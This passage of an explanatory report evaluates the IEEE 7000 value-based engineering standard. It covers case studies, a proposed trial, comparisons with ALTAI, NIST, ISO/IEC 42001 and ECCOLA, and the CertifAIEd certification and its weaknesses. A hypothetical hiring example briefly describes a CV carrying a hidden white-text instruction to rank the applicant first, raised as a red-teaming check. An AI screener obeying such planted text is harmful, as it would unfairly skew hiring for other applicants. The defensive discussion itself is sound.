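The Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut used IEEE 7000 in a series of workshops for a client in adult education. Svenja Schröder, msg Plaut's head of requirements engineering, describes the project in an interview published by IEEE Europe, *IEEE 7000 in practice*. The interview does not name the client, but the title of an article by the consultancy identifies it as the training company ibis acam. The two companies were developing new enterprise resource planning software (used for an organisation's everyday administration) with a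 built-in AI assistant.

Schröder reports that the workshops helped the team anticipate risks, examine the business model critically and build trust with the works council, which represents employees. The client liked being able to voice its worries openly. She also says that the process ensured user acceptance early, a strong claim for software that was still in development. The interview includes no figures and no example of a feature that the team changed because of the workshops.

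The works council's involvement is still encouraging. Employees who have to use the software every day can object to things its buyer would not notice, and they spoke for themselves, unlike the students in the telemedicine case.

The FEASTS project applied value-based engineering far outside software, to the large-scale introduction of meat and seafood grown from cells. Its *Ethical impact assessment of cultured meat and seafood* includes a matrix of values and profit and a workshop where participants filled in tables of values. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, reports that the assessment can help stakeholders understand tensions and possible trade-offs. This benefit is modest and believable, but it fits poorly with the insistence of the method's creators that values must not be traded off.

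Participants praised the discussions. In FEASTS's *Workshop exploring ethics of cultured meat and seafood*, one participant calls the event invaluable and says it helped her own work in value-based engineering, so she was unlikely to have been sceptical of the approach. The assessment concerned a whole industry, so there was no single design that a team could have built in two ways and compared.

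In defence, *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) connects IEEE 7000 with the German armed forces' leadership doctrine, under which soldiers remain citizens who answer to their own conscience. The catalogue of the armed forces' university in Hamburg links the study to a project that is building a simulation environment for AI-based tactical decisions. In March 2023 the Fraunhofer research institute FKIE presented the method to a forum on the Future Combat Air System, a European fighter programme. Its slides use two of Spiekermann's examples, a forest and a digital teddy bear.

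This shows that some people in defence take the method seriously, but not that it makes military systems safer. A simulator would be a good place to test that. Researchers could run the same scenarios with two versions of a decision aid, one from a team that used IEEE 7000 and one from a team that didn't, and count how often each recommends an attack that a panel of officers and lawyers would reject.

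### Who ran the studies

Spiekermann, who wrote the standard's first draft, helped produce all the figures from the student experiment, the telemedicine case and Yoma. Her university, WU Vienna, also has a stake in the standard, which its *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* presents as the outcome of a five-year project that she led. Bednar worked on the experiment as a doctoral student. In her dissertation, *Bridging ethics and technology design* (2023), she thanks Spiekermann as her supervisor, and Spiekermann was also its first examiner. In the training provider's case, the person describing the benefits works for the consultancy that ran the workshops, and the interview appeared on the IEEE's European site.

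None of this makes the results false. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the weaknesses of their experiment, including the use of students, and they published the numbers that show why "10 times more" is misleading. The bigger problem is that people who develop a method also decide what to compare it with. They chose roadmapping because companies still use it widely, citing a survey in which 89% of product managers said they maintained a roadmap. That's a fair reason, but a company already worried about ethics would want to know whether IEEE 7000 works better than Value Sensitive Design, a published checklist or an afternoon with a few well-chosen critics, and the experiment doesn't help with that choice.

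Winkler's thesis on how to evaluate such methods isn't independent either. Motnikar and colleagues' study of the career-counselling chatbot comes closest to measuring a product, but it began after the chatbot launched, so it doesn't show whether a team using IEEE 7000 would have prevented the problems.

No measurements support the financial claim either. Spiekermann and Winkler write that value-based engineering "leads to more sustained investments", but the student experiment counted ideas, and the telemedicine case ended before there was a product that could earn money.

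### What a convincing trial would measure

A better experiment would give the same brief, budget and deadline to, say, 30 professional software teams and assign them at random to three groups. One group would follow IEEE 7000. Another would spend the same number of hours listing who the product could hurt and how, without the moral theories or the rest of the process. The third would work as usual. All the teams would have to build the product.

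Assessors who didn't know which team had built which product would then test the products with users and with people who don't use them but are affected by them. For a shop app like the one in the students' project, they could check whether older customers understood what they had agreed to and whether customers without a smartphone had to wait longer for help. They should also record what the process cost, how long it delayed the launch and how many of the team's ethical requirements made it into the product.

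The accuracy of a team's list of harms would matter much more than its length. Suppose ten serious problems turn up in the first year. One team had predicted 60 problems, including eight of the ten, and another had predicted 12, including seven. The first team foresaw one more of the serious problems but gave its engineers 52 false alarms to deal with, compared with the second team's five. The first team would still have scored much higher on the measures used in the student experiment.

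The researchers could start with data they already have. Foodora later drew public criticism for low pay and harsh treatment of its couriers. The students working on the courier app did think of exhaustion and powerlessness, and the researchers could easily check how many of the 12 had foreseen the problems reported in the news. A comparison with a new group would need a different product, one whose failures are less well known, because the new members might have read about Foodora.

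A trial could also test enforcement directly. Researchers could tell half of the teams using IEEE 7000 at the start that an outside assessor will inspect their Value Register, and that they will lose part of their fee if it has serious gaps. The other half would get the same training and instructions but no inspection. If the inspected teams built noticeably better products, the difference would be due to enforcement, and a buyer would have a reason to pay for the inspection.

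## How the standard differs from self-assessment lists and developer guidance

A company that can't spare weeks for interviews, rankings and threat analyses can use quicker methods to consider ethics. It can fill in a *self-assessment list*, a set of questions about its own system, usually grouped under principles such as privacy or fairness. Or its engineers can follow *developer guidance*, practical advice on building a system responsibly. Both are voluntary, like IEEE 7000, but unlike the standard, they don't contain requirements that a company could claim to conform to.

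Under IEEE 7000, a process standard, the team identifies the values itself, starts before there is a design and leaves a Value Register that an assessor can compare with the standard's clauses. Self-assessment lists and developer guidance differ on each of these points.

### The EU's assessment list

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) comes from a group of 52 experts that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group tried out an early version with more than 350 stakeholders and presented the final one on 17 July 2020 (European Commission, 2020). The list has seven requirements. The questions below are shortened from samples in Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham's review, *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023).

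| Requirement | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Is there a "stop" button or a procedure to abort an operation safely? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Did you red-team the system, meaning attack it yourselves to find weaknesses? |
| Privacy and data governance | Can people flag privacy problems? |
| Transparency | Can you trace which data led to a decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Do you have procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias? |
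| Societal and environmental well-being | Does the system affect human work? |
| Accountability | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

In response to feedback from the pilot, the group shortened the list, separated legal obligations from recommendations and let users skip questions that don't apply to them. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a company can use ALTAI for a system it is developing, buying or already running, and may add or leave out questions as it sees fit.

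The group recommends that developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, buyers and front-line staff answer the questions together. The suggested team doesn't include the people the system would judge or monitor, though several questions are about consulting them. The web tool then draws a chart with a score for each requirement and lists recommendations. Only the company sees the results. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* includes a disclaimer that the results don't guarantee compliance with the seven requirements.

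The tool's scores are hard to interpret. Radclyffe and his co-authors point out that users can't see how much each question counts or what the tool does with written answers. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a project on AI assistants for industry that ran into this problem. A team of business and technical people scored the project's system lower on human oversight and societal well-being than on the other five requirements, but the tool gave no recommendations for either.

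The expert group has since disbanded, though its web tool was still online in June 2026. In 2023 Radclyffe and colleagues expected regulation to follow and wanted public bodies to require ALTAI in their own AI projects. Regulation came with the EU's AI Act, but ALTAI stayed optional.

### Frameworks for whole organisations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, which is also voluntary, on 26 January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. For a particular system, "map" means working out the context and who could get hurt, "measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. An accompanying playbook suggests actions for each function.

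The framework starts from a fixed set of characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. Organisations can decide how much of the framework to apply, so outsiders have no minimum requirement to check them against.

Since then, NIST has published a profile for generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure (April 2026), both listed on its main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST was still revising version 1.0 in August 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

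Letting someone else choose the values has a drawback. A company that relies on the framework for its ethical questions could stop considering the climate because a government changed its mind, even though the company's data centres use as much electricity as before. Under IEEE 7000, the environment is one of the seven criteria for ranking values, and no single government can delete it. However, the company's managers may care about the climate even less than the government does.

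ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. Like IEEE 7000, it is a process standard that contains requirements. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where data come from. The organisation must state in writing which controls it uses and why it leaves out the others.

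ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE 7000 differ mainly in scope. An insurer with forty AI systems could use ISO/IEC 42001 to make sure that each has an owner and an impact assessment, but that standard doesn't include a method like IEEE 7000's three moral questions for finding out what customers value in a particular system. IEEE 7000 is applied to one system at a time, and repeating the process forty times would be very expensive.

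### Cards and other tools for developers

*ECCOLA* (2021), by Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, presents a deck of 21 cards for software teams. The topics come partly from the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and the guidelines behind ALTAI. Each card explains why an issue matters, what to do about it and how it might look in practice. At the start of a development cycle, the team picks the cards that fit the coming work, then discusses them and records its decisions.

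*Auditing AI systems in practice* contains a similar set of cards, each pairing a question with recommendations. One question is whether the task is completely clear, and the advice is to define the outcome the system should optimise and to discuss alternatives. A company could use these cards as a self-assessment list by scoring its answers, so lists and guidance are not clearly separate.

The biggest problem with guidance is that nobody has to read it. Zimmermann and colleagues complain that busy engineers can easily ignore documents they have to look up, and they want tools that bring ethics into daily work. They built a simple prototype that searches a project's code and documents for signs that a value is at risk, much as a spell checker marks errors. It worked technically but raised ethical concerns of its own, and they want more research before taking it further.

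| Document | Who chooses the values | When it applies | What record it leaves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | The expert group, though users may add or drop questions | At any time, even after purchase | A confidential chart and recommendations | Normally only the company |
| NIST framework | NIST, with priorities left to the organisation | Throughout a system's life | No fixed format | Anyone with access, but without a pass mark |
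| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, which must consider the listed controls | Continuously, for all systems it covers | Policies, assessments and audit reports | Internal auditors and certification bodies |
| ECCOLA | The makers of the cards, from which the team picks | In each development cycle | The team's notes | Mostly the team |
| IEEE 7000 | The company and its stakeholders | From the first concept | The Value Register | An assessor who gets to see the register |

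### One hiring system, two methods

Suppose a supermarket chain gets 20,000 applications a year for warehouse jobs and wants software that reads CVs and shortlists about three in ten applicants. The figures in this example are illustrative.

A manager, a developer, a lawyer and a recruiter could work through ALTAI in an afternoon or two. The fairness questions would probably prompt them to compare how often the software shortlists men and women. They might find that it shortlists 30% of men and 28% of women, and they could then truthfully answer that they had tested for bias. Other questions are about whether people who use screen readers can apply, whether recruiters might lose skills, and whether a harmed applicant has redress. The question about red-teaming might lead the developer to try a CV that contains an instruction to rank the applicant first, written in white text that a human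 reader wouldn't see.

With IEEE 7000, the chain would also invite applicants, including people returning to work after caring for a child or a parent. Suppose one of them asks how the software treats a two-year gap in a CV, and the team finds that it shortlists only 18% of people with such gaps. The comparison of men and women did not reveal this because these applicants were a small part of the total.

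The team might find other problems by asking the moral questions. If every large employer in town bought the same software, an applicant it ranked low might never get an interview at any of them. Applicants might learn to write for the software, and recruiters might stop reading CVs at all. The team could respond with two ethical value requirements. Applicants with a caring gap must reach the shortlist at a rate at least 90% of that for equally qualified applicants without one, and anyone the software rejects must be able to have a recruiter read the application within five working days.

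| Problem | ALTAI | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|
| Different results for men and women | Very likely finds it | Likely finds it |
| Penalty for caring gaps | Finds it if the team thinks of this group | Likely finds it if carers are in the room |
| Rejection by every employer with the same software | Might find it through a broad question about society | Likely finds it, because the team imagines use at scale |
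| Hidden instructions in a CV | Likely finds it through red-teaming | Finds it only if someone on the team knows about such attacks |
| Form that screen readers can't read | Very likely finds it | Finds it if a blind applicant takes part or the team checks the law |

These are judgements about what the questions would prompt, not results from a trial. A careful team could do much better with ALTAI than this one, since one of its questions is whether some groups might suffer disproportionately. A team using IEEE 7000 could also miss the problem of caring gaps if it invited only recruiters to its workshops.

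The NIST playbook warns that some techniques for reducing bias use demographic information and may conflict with laws against intentional discrimination. Neither method would resolve such a conflict, so the chain would need a lawyer who knows the country's employment law.

Most employers would probably buy such software ready-made, which favours ALTAI. The chain could go through the list before signing the contract and ask the supplier for any answers it lacked. IEEE 7000 would be more useful to the supplier, which can still change the design.

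### Do lists and guidance change developers' work?

The research mostly measures whether people notice ethical problems, and much less often whether they build anything differently.

Karen Boyd ran one of the few experiments, described in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). She gave 23 participants a machine learning task with a dataset she had chosen for its ethical problems, and asked them to think aloud. Eleven of them also got a datasheet, a document that explains where data came from and what it is suitable for. They mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and a participant who mentions a problem in a study may still ship the product when a deadline is close.

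For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who work on AI products. Fairness work at the participants' companies often depended on a few individuals who cared about it, and a checklist could give those individuals a formal reason to raise concerns. It would have to fit the way teams already worked, or people would treat it as a formality. The study collected opinions and didn't compare products made with and without the checklist.

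*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) provides better data on what developers do when documentation is voluntary. The paper examines the model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They most often neglected the sections that a worried outsider would read first: limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

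Experience in surgery suggests that forcing people to use a checklist may not make it work. In eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff adopted a 19-item safety checklist (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). The Canadian province of Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly how often they used such checklists. At 101 of these hospitals, deaths went from 0.71% before adoption to 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be chance (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014). Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But public reporting could make a hospital tick the boxes without making the surgeon stop and listen to the nurse. A buyer who demanded a completed ALTAI from every supplier might likewise get completed forms without any change in how the suppliers work.

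### For and against lists

Spiekermann fears that a list could narrow a team's attention, and the hiring example shows how. Once the team has compared men and women, it has an answer and can move on. She and Winkler also argue that lists of principles mostly help to avoid harm. A system could satisfy every principle without having a purpose worth pursuing. The supermarket's software, for example, might treat all applicants equally but benefit only the people who wanted a smaller recruitment department.

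Box-ticking seems to me a more serious problem than narrow attention, because it affects even a perfect list.

A company can truthfully answer yes to "Did you consider diversity in the data?" after a two-minute conversation. Radclyffe and his co-authors note that companies using ALTAI assess themselves, and that the tool doesn't adjust for risk, so a system that allocates aeroplane seats faces the same questions as one that helps to fly the aeroplane. They still think that scores would protect trust after a failure. A company with a low score could say that it knew about the weakness and was working on it, and one with a high score could say that it had done everything reasonable. But a high score is weak support for that claim when the company awarded it to itself.

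The main argument for lists is that they take less time. Five people who spend half a day on ALTAI use about 20 working hours. Twelve people who attend four days of IEEE 7000 workshops use nearly 400 hours before anyone has written a requirement. Spiekermann observes that technical departments often deal with ethics only after an audit finds a security hole or a new law forces them to act. Without a list, such a department would realistically do nothing. She also considers public commitments to basic values enormously important, because they raise awareness and get engineers to work on the technical side.

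Lists can also set minimum requirements, but ALTAI's are low. A team using it has to look at seven areas, but none has a minimum result, and the company may drop questions. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger collection of risk questions, built at Australia's national science agency and linked to emerging rules such as the AI Act. More questions cover more risks, but they also take longer to answer, and a bored team can answer more of them without much thought.

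### Using a list within IEEE 7000

The supermarket's software supplier could combine the standard with ALTAI by leaving the list out of the first workshops. Once stakeholders have answered the moral questions, the team compares the list with the values it has found. This comparison fits into conceptual analysis, and the standard's own annex of typical values can serve the same purpose. Zimmermann and his co-authors include a technique for working through that annex.

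The team compares each ALTAI question that applies to the system with the Value Register. If no entry matches, the team adds one or records why it isn't needed. The red-teaming question would lead the team to add the threat of hidden instructions. The team then replaces "Did you test for bias?" with a numerical requirement, such as the 90% threshold for people with caring gaps. Developers can use cards like ECCOLA's to revisit these requirements in each cycle, and a supplier that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can make someone responsible for checking that they do.

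ALTAI can also help an outside assessor find issues the team never considered. She can pick ten of its questions and look for matching entries in the register, which on its own shows only what the team wrote.

A small company could also use a self-assessment list to decide whether the full process is worth the money. The company would pay for the workshops if the answers showed that the system could lead to someone losing their job, and would stop at the list if the system did something minor, such as sorting a lunch menu. The risk is that the people who fill in the list will already be thinking about privacy and fairness when the workshops start, so somebody else should run the workshops.

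## Conformity claims and certificates

Suppose the fashion retailer finishes its app and wants to advertise that it followed IEEE 7000. It can declare this itself or pay an outside assessor to confirm it. Customers will probably read either statement as a promise about the app, although conformity is about how the team worked.

### What a conforming project has to show

Clause 4 of IEEE 7000, a short clause headed "Conformance", sets out the terms for claiming conformity. According to *Application of Systems Engineering Standards*, part of the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK, such clauses identify what an organisation must do to claim either conformity or "tailored conformance", which covers requirements the organisation has adapted to its own needs. An organisation can claim full conformity with ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the model for IEEE 7000's processes, by achieving all the required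 outcomes or carrying out all the required tasks.

IEEE 7000 has a similar layout, with a list of outcomes and a list of activities and tasks in each of its five process clauses. ISO/IEC/IEEE permit "no deviation" from mandatory requirements, so a team that skipped one, such as ranking the values, could not honestly claim to have met the whole standard. A company that makes a narrower claim should name the parts it left out.

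The Art of Service's *IEEE 7000*, a compliance vendor's summary, divides the five processes into 28 tasks. It is an interpretation, not the official text, but it gives a good idea of what an assessor would look for. The last column below shows what the retailer might present.

| Process | Tasks | Example of a task | Possible evidence for the shop app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the context | 8 | Gather social, legal and environmental information on feasibility | Dated feasibility reports |
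| Finding and ranking values | 7 | Obtain approval for the ranked values | The ranking, with the executives' signatures |
| Defining requirements | 5 | Validate the ethical value requirements with stakeholders | Older customers' comments on the three-minute target |
| Risk-based design | 5 | Verify and validate the design and keep it under review | Test results for the consent screen |
| Managing transparency | 3 | Share the collected information through a "Case for Ethics" | The document itself |

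The Value Register would hold much of this evidence. An assessor would also want to see who filled the roles in clause 6, because a project with no Value Lead would have trouble showing who guided the work on values.

### Who may check

The standard's scope clause lists auditors, "potential certifiers" and government agencies among those a company can show its value choices to. A department store that wanted to buy the app could also have its own staff inspect the records, if the contract allowed it.

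Auditors may disagree about what the standard requires. If a retailer invited 12 older customers and nobody from a privacy group, one auditor might accept that choice of stakeholders and another might not. They can't ask the IEEE to settle the disagreement, because the standard's front matter states that the IEEE "does not respond to interpretation requests".

Auditors also have few earlier cases to compare with. In the foreword to the British edition of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, published in May 2023, the national committee urged caution because the standard had "not been widely used internationally". The committee also doubted that the standard was useful on its own, and noted that it had been unable to submit technical comments.

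### Process, product or person

A certificate can cover an organisation's process, a product or a person's competence. Advertising often leaves unclear which one it covers, so it helps to ask exactly what the assessor examined.

| Object | Example | What a buyer learns | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how an organisation manages AI | The organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities and audits itself | A particular product may treat people badly |
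| Product | IEEE CertifAIEd | An assessor and a certifier examined evidence about one system | The system may change, or the criteria may miss a harm |
| Person | Austrian Standards' certificate in value-based engineering | Someone passed an exam on the method | That person's manager may ignore the advice |

No established scheme seems to certify that a project followed IEEE 7000 itself. The closest existing certificates are for products and people.

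### How a product gets the CertifAIEd mark

IEEE CertifAIEd is a certification programme for what the IEEE calls autonomous intelligent systems, which include most AI products. It has four sets of criteria, which IEEE (2021) describes roughly as follows:

- *Transparency:* openness about the values built into a system and the choices its developers made.
- *Accountability:* people and organisations remain responsible for what the system does, even if it learns or acts by itself.
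- *Algorithmic bias:* prevention of systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes.
- *Privacy:* respect for people's private lives and public identities.

An IEEE guide for developers sets out four phases. In the *enquiry* phase, the developers explain to an authorised assessor how the system works and whom it affects, and the developers and assessor agree on what the assessment will cover.

The next step is *ethical profiling*. The assessor and the developers consider how the system could support or undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity, trust and fairness, and how likely and serious each effect would be. The resulting profile determines which of the four sets of criteria apply. Software that shortlists job applicants would almost certainly have to meet the bias criteria, but a program that predicts when a lift needs repairs might not.

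During the *assessment*, the developers submit evidence for each criterion, such as technical documents, screenshots, meeting minutes, strategy papers and organisational charts. The assessor comments on the evidence, and the developers compile it into a Case for Ethics, a document in which they argue that the system and its use are ethically sound. The same term appears in IEEE 7000, which has an informative annex on it.

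Finally, an authorised certifier reviews the Case for Ethics and writes a report on how well the product meets each criterion. If the result is good enough, the certifier issues the certificate and the mark, and the product goes into a public registry.

The certificate covers one product, but IEEE also describes the programme as assessing "ethics governance" during design and implementation, and much of the evidence is about the organisation. Minutes of a meeting on bias may show that managers took the subject seriously, but a buyer would still want to know how the software treats women with gaps in their CVs.

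#### The assessors

In July 2026, IEEE's list of authorised assessors had about 300 names, in two grades (assessor and lead assessor). Ali Hessami, who chaired the IEEE 7000 working group, is a lead assessor. A lead assessor's authorisation certificate, IEEE's *Certificate of Recognition*, is valid for two years.

#### How long the mark lasts

The rules for products are less clear. IEEE's programme page gives no period of validity for the product mark and no rule for withdrawing it. The contract between the certifier and the company may cover both, but customers who see the mark can't tell whether a product would lose it after a scandal or a complete redesign. They can, however, look up the product in the registry.

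A company that can't lose its certificate has only one reason to keep meeting the criteria, which is to earn the next certificate. This is a serious gap in a scheme that people might want to rely on for enforcement.

#### "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd"

In 2026 the IEEE also offered a lesser mark, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". Lead assessors who pass a further course can buy a licence, carry out what the IEEE calls a "basic review" and submit the product for a registry listing. The IEEE says these assessments do not meet the requirements for full certification.

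| Fee | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's licence | $999 a year | The assessor |
| Registry listing for one assessment | $499 a year | The company |
| Upgrade to full certification | $2,999 once, less the listing fee | The company |

The price of full certification without this route depends on the product's size and the scope of the assessment. The lesser mark could help a small company that wants an outside opinion before spending more. But the two marks have almost the same name, and a hurried customer is unlikely to notice that "assessed" means less than "certified".

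### Do the criteria come from IEEE 7000?

Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024), an article about the Austrian start-up, describes the CertifAIEd criteria as "derived from the IEEE 7000-2021". If that were true, the CertifAIEd mark would be indirect evidence that a developer had followed much of the standard.

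CertifAIEd began in 2018 and its first criteria date from 2019, but the IEEE did not publish IEEE 7000 until September 2021, so the published standard could not have been the source of those criteria. They could have drawn on drafts of the standard, since Spiekermann wrote the first one in 2017. The two efforts also shared some people and ideas, and both use a Case for Ethics, but this overlap does not show that one was the source of the other.

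An IEEE 7000 team asks stakeholders which values matter for its system and writes its own requirements, whereas a CertifAIEd assessor starts from 26 values and then applies criteria that the IEEE has already written. Those criteria cover four subjects, which are closer to other standards in the series, such as 7001 on transparency and 7003 on bias, than to IEEE 7000 itself.

In its guide for developers, the IEEE recommends the 7000 series as preparation and describes it as "complementing" the certification framework. Soler Garrido and colleagues also analysed the criteria as a separate group of documents from the 7000 standards. A company can therefore earn the mark without following IEEE 7000, and a company that has followed it must still go through all four phases.

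### Vienna and Digicust

On 15 November 2021, the IEEE announced that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the CertifAIEd mark. The mark applied to a piece of software, not to the city's whole administration. Peter Weinelt, whom the announcement calls deputy director general, said that "we" had "our program" certified. The announcement does not name the software or describe what it does, so residents could not have learned from it which decisions the certificate covered.

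Digicust received its certificate three years later. The company uses AI to automate customs clearance, where a mistake could let an unsafe product into the country. The testing company TÜV SÜD assessed it over about a year, finishing in summer 2024. The certificate was TÜV SÜD's first for an ethically responsible AI application. TÜV SÜD's head of AI quality, who did the audit, said the certification highlighted Digicust's goal of designing an application that is "demonstrably fairer and more trustworthy" and goes beyond what the law requires.

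The article gives no measurements to show whether Digicust reached that goal. Neither the article nor the IEEE's announcement about Vienna mentions any change made because of an audit. A developers' guide promises frequent design improvements from certification but gives no example.

These are the two best-documented certificates. In 2026, IEEE's overview page still used a quotation from Vienna's announcement as its testimonial from a certified organisation. A programme with many well-known customers would probably have added a newer one by then. The registry lists only the products that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many were refused. That number would make the number of certificates more informative, because a certifier that never refuses anyone puts little pressure on applicants.

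### Certificates for people

Austrian Standards, Austria's standards body, offers the certificate most directly connected to IEEE 7000, which is for "value-based engineering ambassadors". Its *Zertifizierungsprogramm P90 Certified Value-based Engineering Ambassador (VBE-A)* (2024) explicitly limits the certificate to the competence of individuals.

Candidates need 24 hours of relevant training or a year of relevant experience. They then have an hour to answer 30 multiple-choice questions, half of them about a case study. Each question has one to three correct answers out of four, and candidates lose points for wrong ones. The pass mark is 60%, or 108 of 180 points.

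Candidates may use books, course notes and the internet for research. An open-book exam can fairly test whether someone can apply a standard, since engineers can also consult the text at work. But a candidate with internet access could ask a chatbot, so the exam's value depends on how the examiners enforce the rule that internet use is for research only.

The certificate costs €410 before tax and lasts three years, according to Austrian Standards' *Value-based engineering ambassador*. Renewal costs €259 and requires another 24 hours of training and evidence of relevant work, but no new exam. Holders should be able to help create a Value Register and turn a concept of operations into requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler want more from a Value Lead, who should combine philosophy, engineering and system knowledge.

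IEEE has its own CertifAIEd certificate for professionals, which requires at least a year of experience using AI at work. The training covers ethics profiling and the four sets of criteria, so the certificate is a qualification in a different method from IEEE 7000.

An employer can reasonably use either certificate to choose among applicants, but neither is good evidence about a product. A retailer could hire a certified ambassador, hear her concerns about an app's consent screen, and launch the app unchanged. She would keep her certificate, and the retailer could still mention it in its marketing.

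### Schemes in preparation

Two IEEE projects could fill some of the gaps. One is P7999.2, the planned part on certifying organisations for their ethics oversight. If it produces a working scheme, a certifier could examine whether a company gives someone like the ambassador any power.

A separate working group is developing P8000.1, a standard method for assessing how trustworthy an AI system is. According to IEEE, the IEEE SA Standards Board approved a modified version of the project in September 2025, and the working group approved its first draft on 22 April 2026. The draft still has to pass a ballot.

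A shared method for measuring trustworthiness might help assessors reach the same result from the same evidence, but somebody would still have to set a pass mark. Neither project is a plan to certify conformity with IEEE 7000.

### Can certificates enforce ethics?

The argument for certificates is that companies will improve their products to get a mark that customers like and that the certifier can refuse. If that happens, the certificate has an enforcement effect even though no law requires it.

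Certification could fail if customers don't care about it, if the certifier is too lenient, or if the company can satisfy the criteria with existing documents. Critics focus on the last two problems.

#### The applicant pays the assessor

Companies pay for their own assessments, so an assessor known for failing applicants may struggle to find clients. The profiling phase adds to the problem. IEEE's flyer for applicants, *AI Ethics Certification*, says the assessor and company "agree" on which values the product affects and how strongly. That agreement determines which criteria apply, so a lenient assessor could leave out the criteria most awkward for the company before anyone has looked at the evidence.

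Assessors may also sell help with meeting the criteria, though IEEE specifies that such services are "independent of" a CertifAIEd assessment. This presumably keeps an assessor from doing both jobs at once, but it is less clear whether she could advise a company one year and assess it the next.

The main protection is that a certifier reviews the assessor's work. In Digicust's case, TÜV SÜD both carried out the audit and issued the certificate, so the assessor and the certifier had the same employer, though the review may still have been strict. The article mentions that TÜV SÜD also offers training.

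Financial auditors also take money from the companies they audit, and a large testing company has much more to lose from a scandal than it could earn from one start-up. The risk of scandal can discourage bad certificates, but only if somebody is likely to discover them. People may never notice that certified software ranks some applicants unfairly, whereas they would notice if a certified boiler exploded.

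The IEEE could reduce the conflict of interest without making certification free. It could collect the fees in a common fund, assign assessors at random and have a second assessor repeat a sample of the work. Publishing the certifiers' reports would also help, because a rival or a journalist could check them for mistakes.

#### A good process can produce a bad product

Even an honest certificate for following IEEE 7000 would not prove that a system is ethical. According to the standard's scope clause, using it "cannot guarantee that the system as designed and subsequently built is ethical", because the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people involved.

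Certifying a process makes sense if the process makes harm less likely, even if it doesn't prevent all harm. Hospitals, for example, check that surgeons wash their hands, although some patients of careful surgeons still get infections. There is little evidence on whether following IEEE 7000 makes harm less likely.

A product certificate avoids part of the problem, since the assessor can look at the system itself. But AI products change quickly. If the retailer replaces the model behind its chatbot a month after certification, the certificate will no longer describe the current product, and the new model might not mention the lift to customers who can't climb stairs. A year-long assessment like Digicust's makes this worse, because the developer may well want to change the model before the assessor finishes.

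The retailer could address this by naming the certified version, repeating the tests after every major update and giving up the mark if results get worse. These steps would count as enforcement only if a certifier required them.

#### Ethics washing

"Ethics washing" means using ethical language or symbols for publicity without changing what a company does. Before IEEE 7000 was published, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked how ethics standards, including the IEEE's, could become more than "mere technological 'greenwash'", and suggested that they might need provisions on reporting and accountability.

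The IEEE's marketing does little to ease this worry. The first benefit of certification listed in its flyer is the chance to "project an image of responsibility". The flyer also promises reduced liability and offers the IEEE's established brand, and none of these benefits requires a better product. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) raises the broader concern that a lack of enforceability may limit what voluntary frameworks such as the IEEE 7000 series can do about risks across society.

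Certification can be useful even when a company seeks it for publicity. If a company improves its consent screen only to get a logo for its website, its customers still get a better consent screen. Critics can also challenge the logo more easily than a vague statement that the company "takes ethics seriously". A certificate that takes a year of work is a stronger signal of commitment than a press release.

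Companies that already treat people fairly have the least to fear from an assessment, so they may be the ones that apply. Their certificates could be accurate and still have no enforcement effect, because nobody made them do anything differently. The companies that most need pressure can stay away, and will do so unless someone attaches consequences to not having a certificate.

A buyer can look for ethics washing by asking the certificate holder for the certifier's report and a list of what changed between the enquiry and the certificate. An empty list might mean the product was good from the start, which test results in the report should confirm. If the company can produce only minutes and organisational charts, the buyer has learned little about the product.

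## Whether the law gives the standard any force

Lawmakers and courts can give a voluntary standard legal force without ordering anyone to follow it. They can presume that a company following the standard has complied with the law, name the standard in a statute, accept following it as a defence, or use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. They can also penalise a company that falsely claims to follow it. This last route already applies to IEEE 7000, because liability for false claims covers almost anything a company says about itself. The others depend on whether someone with authority has recognised the standard.

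### How the EU gives standards legal effect

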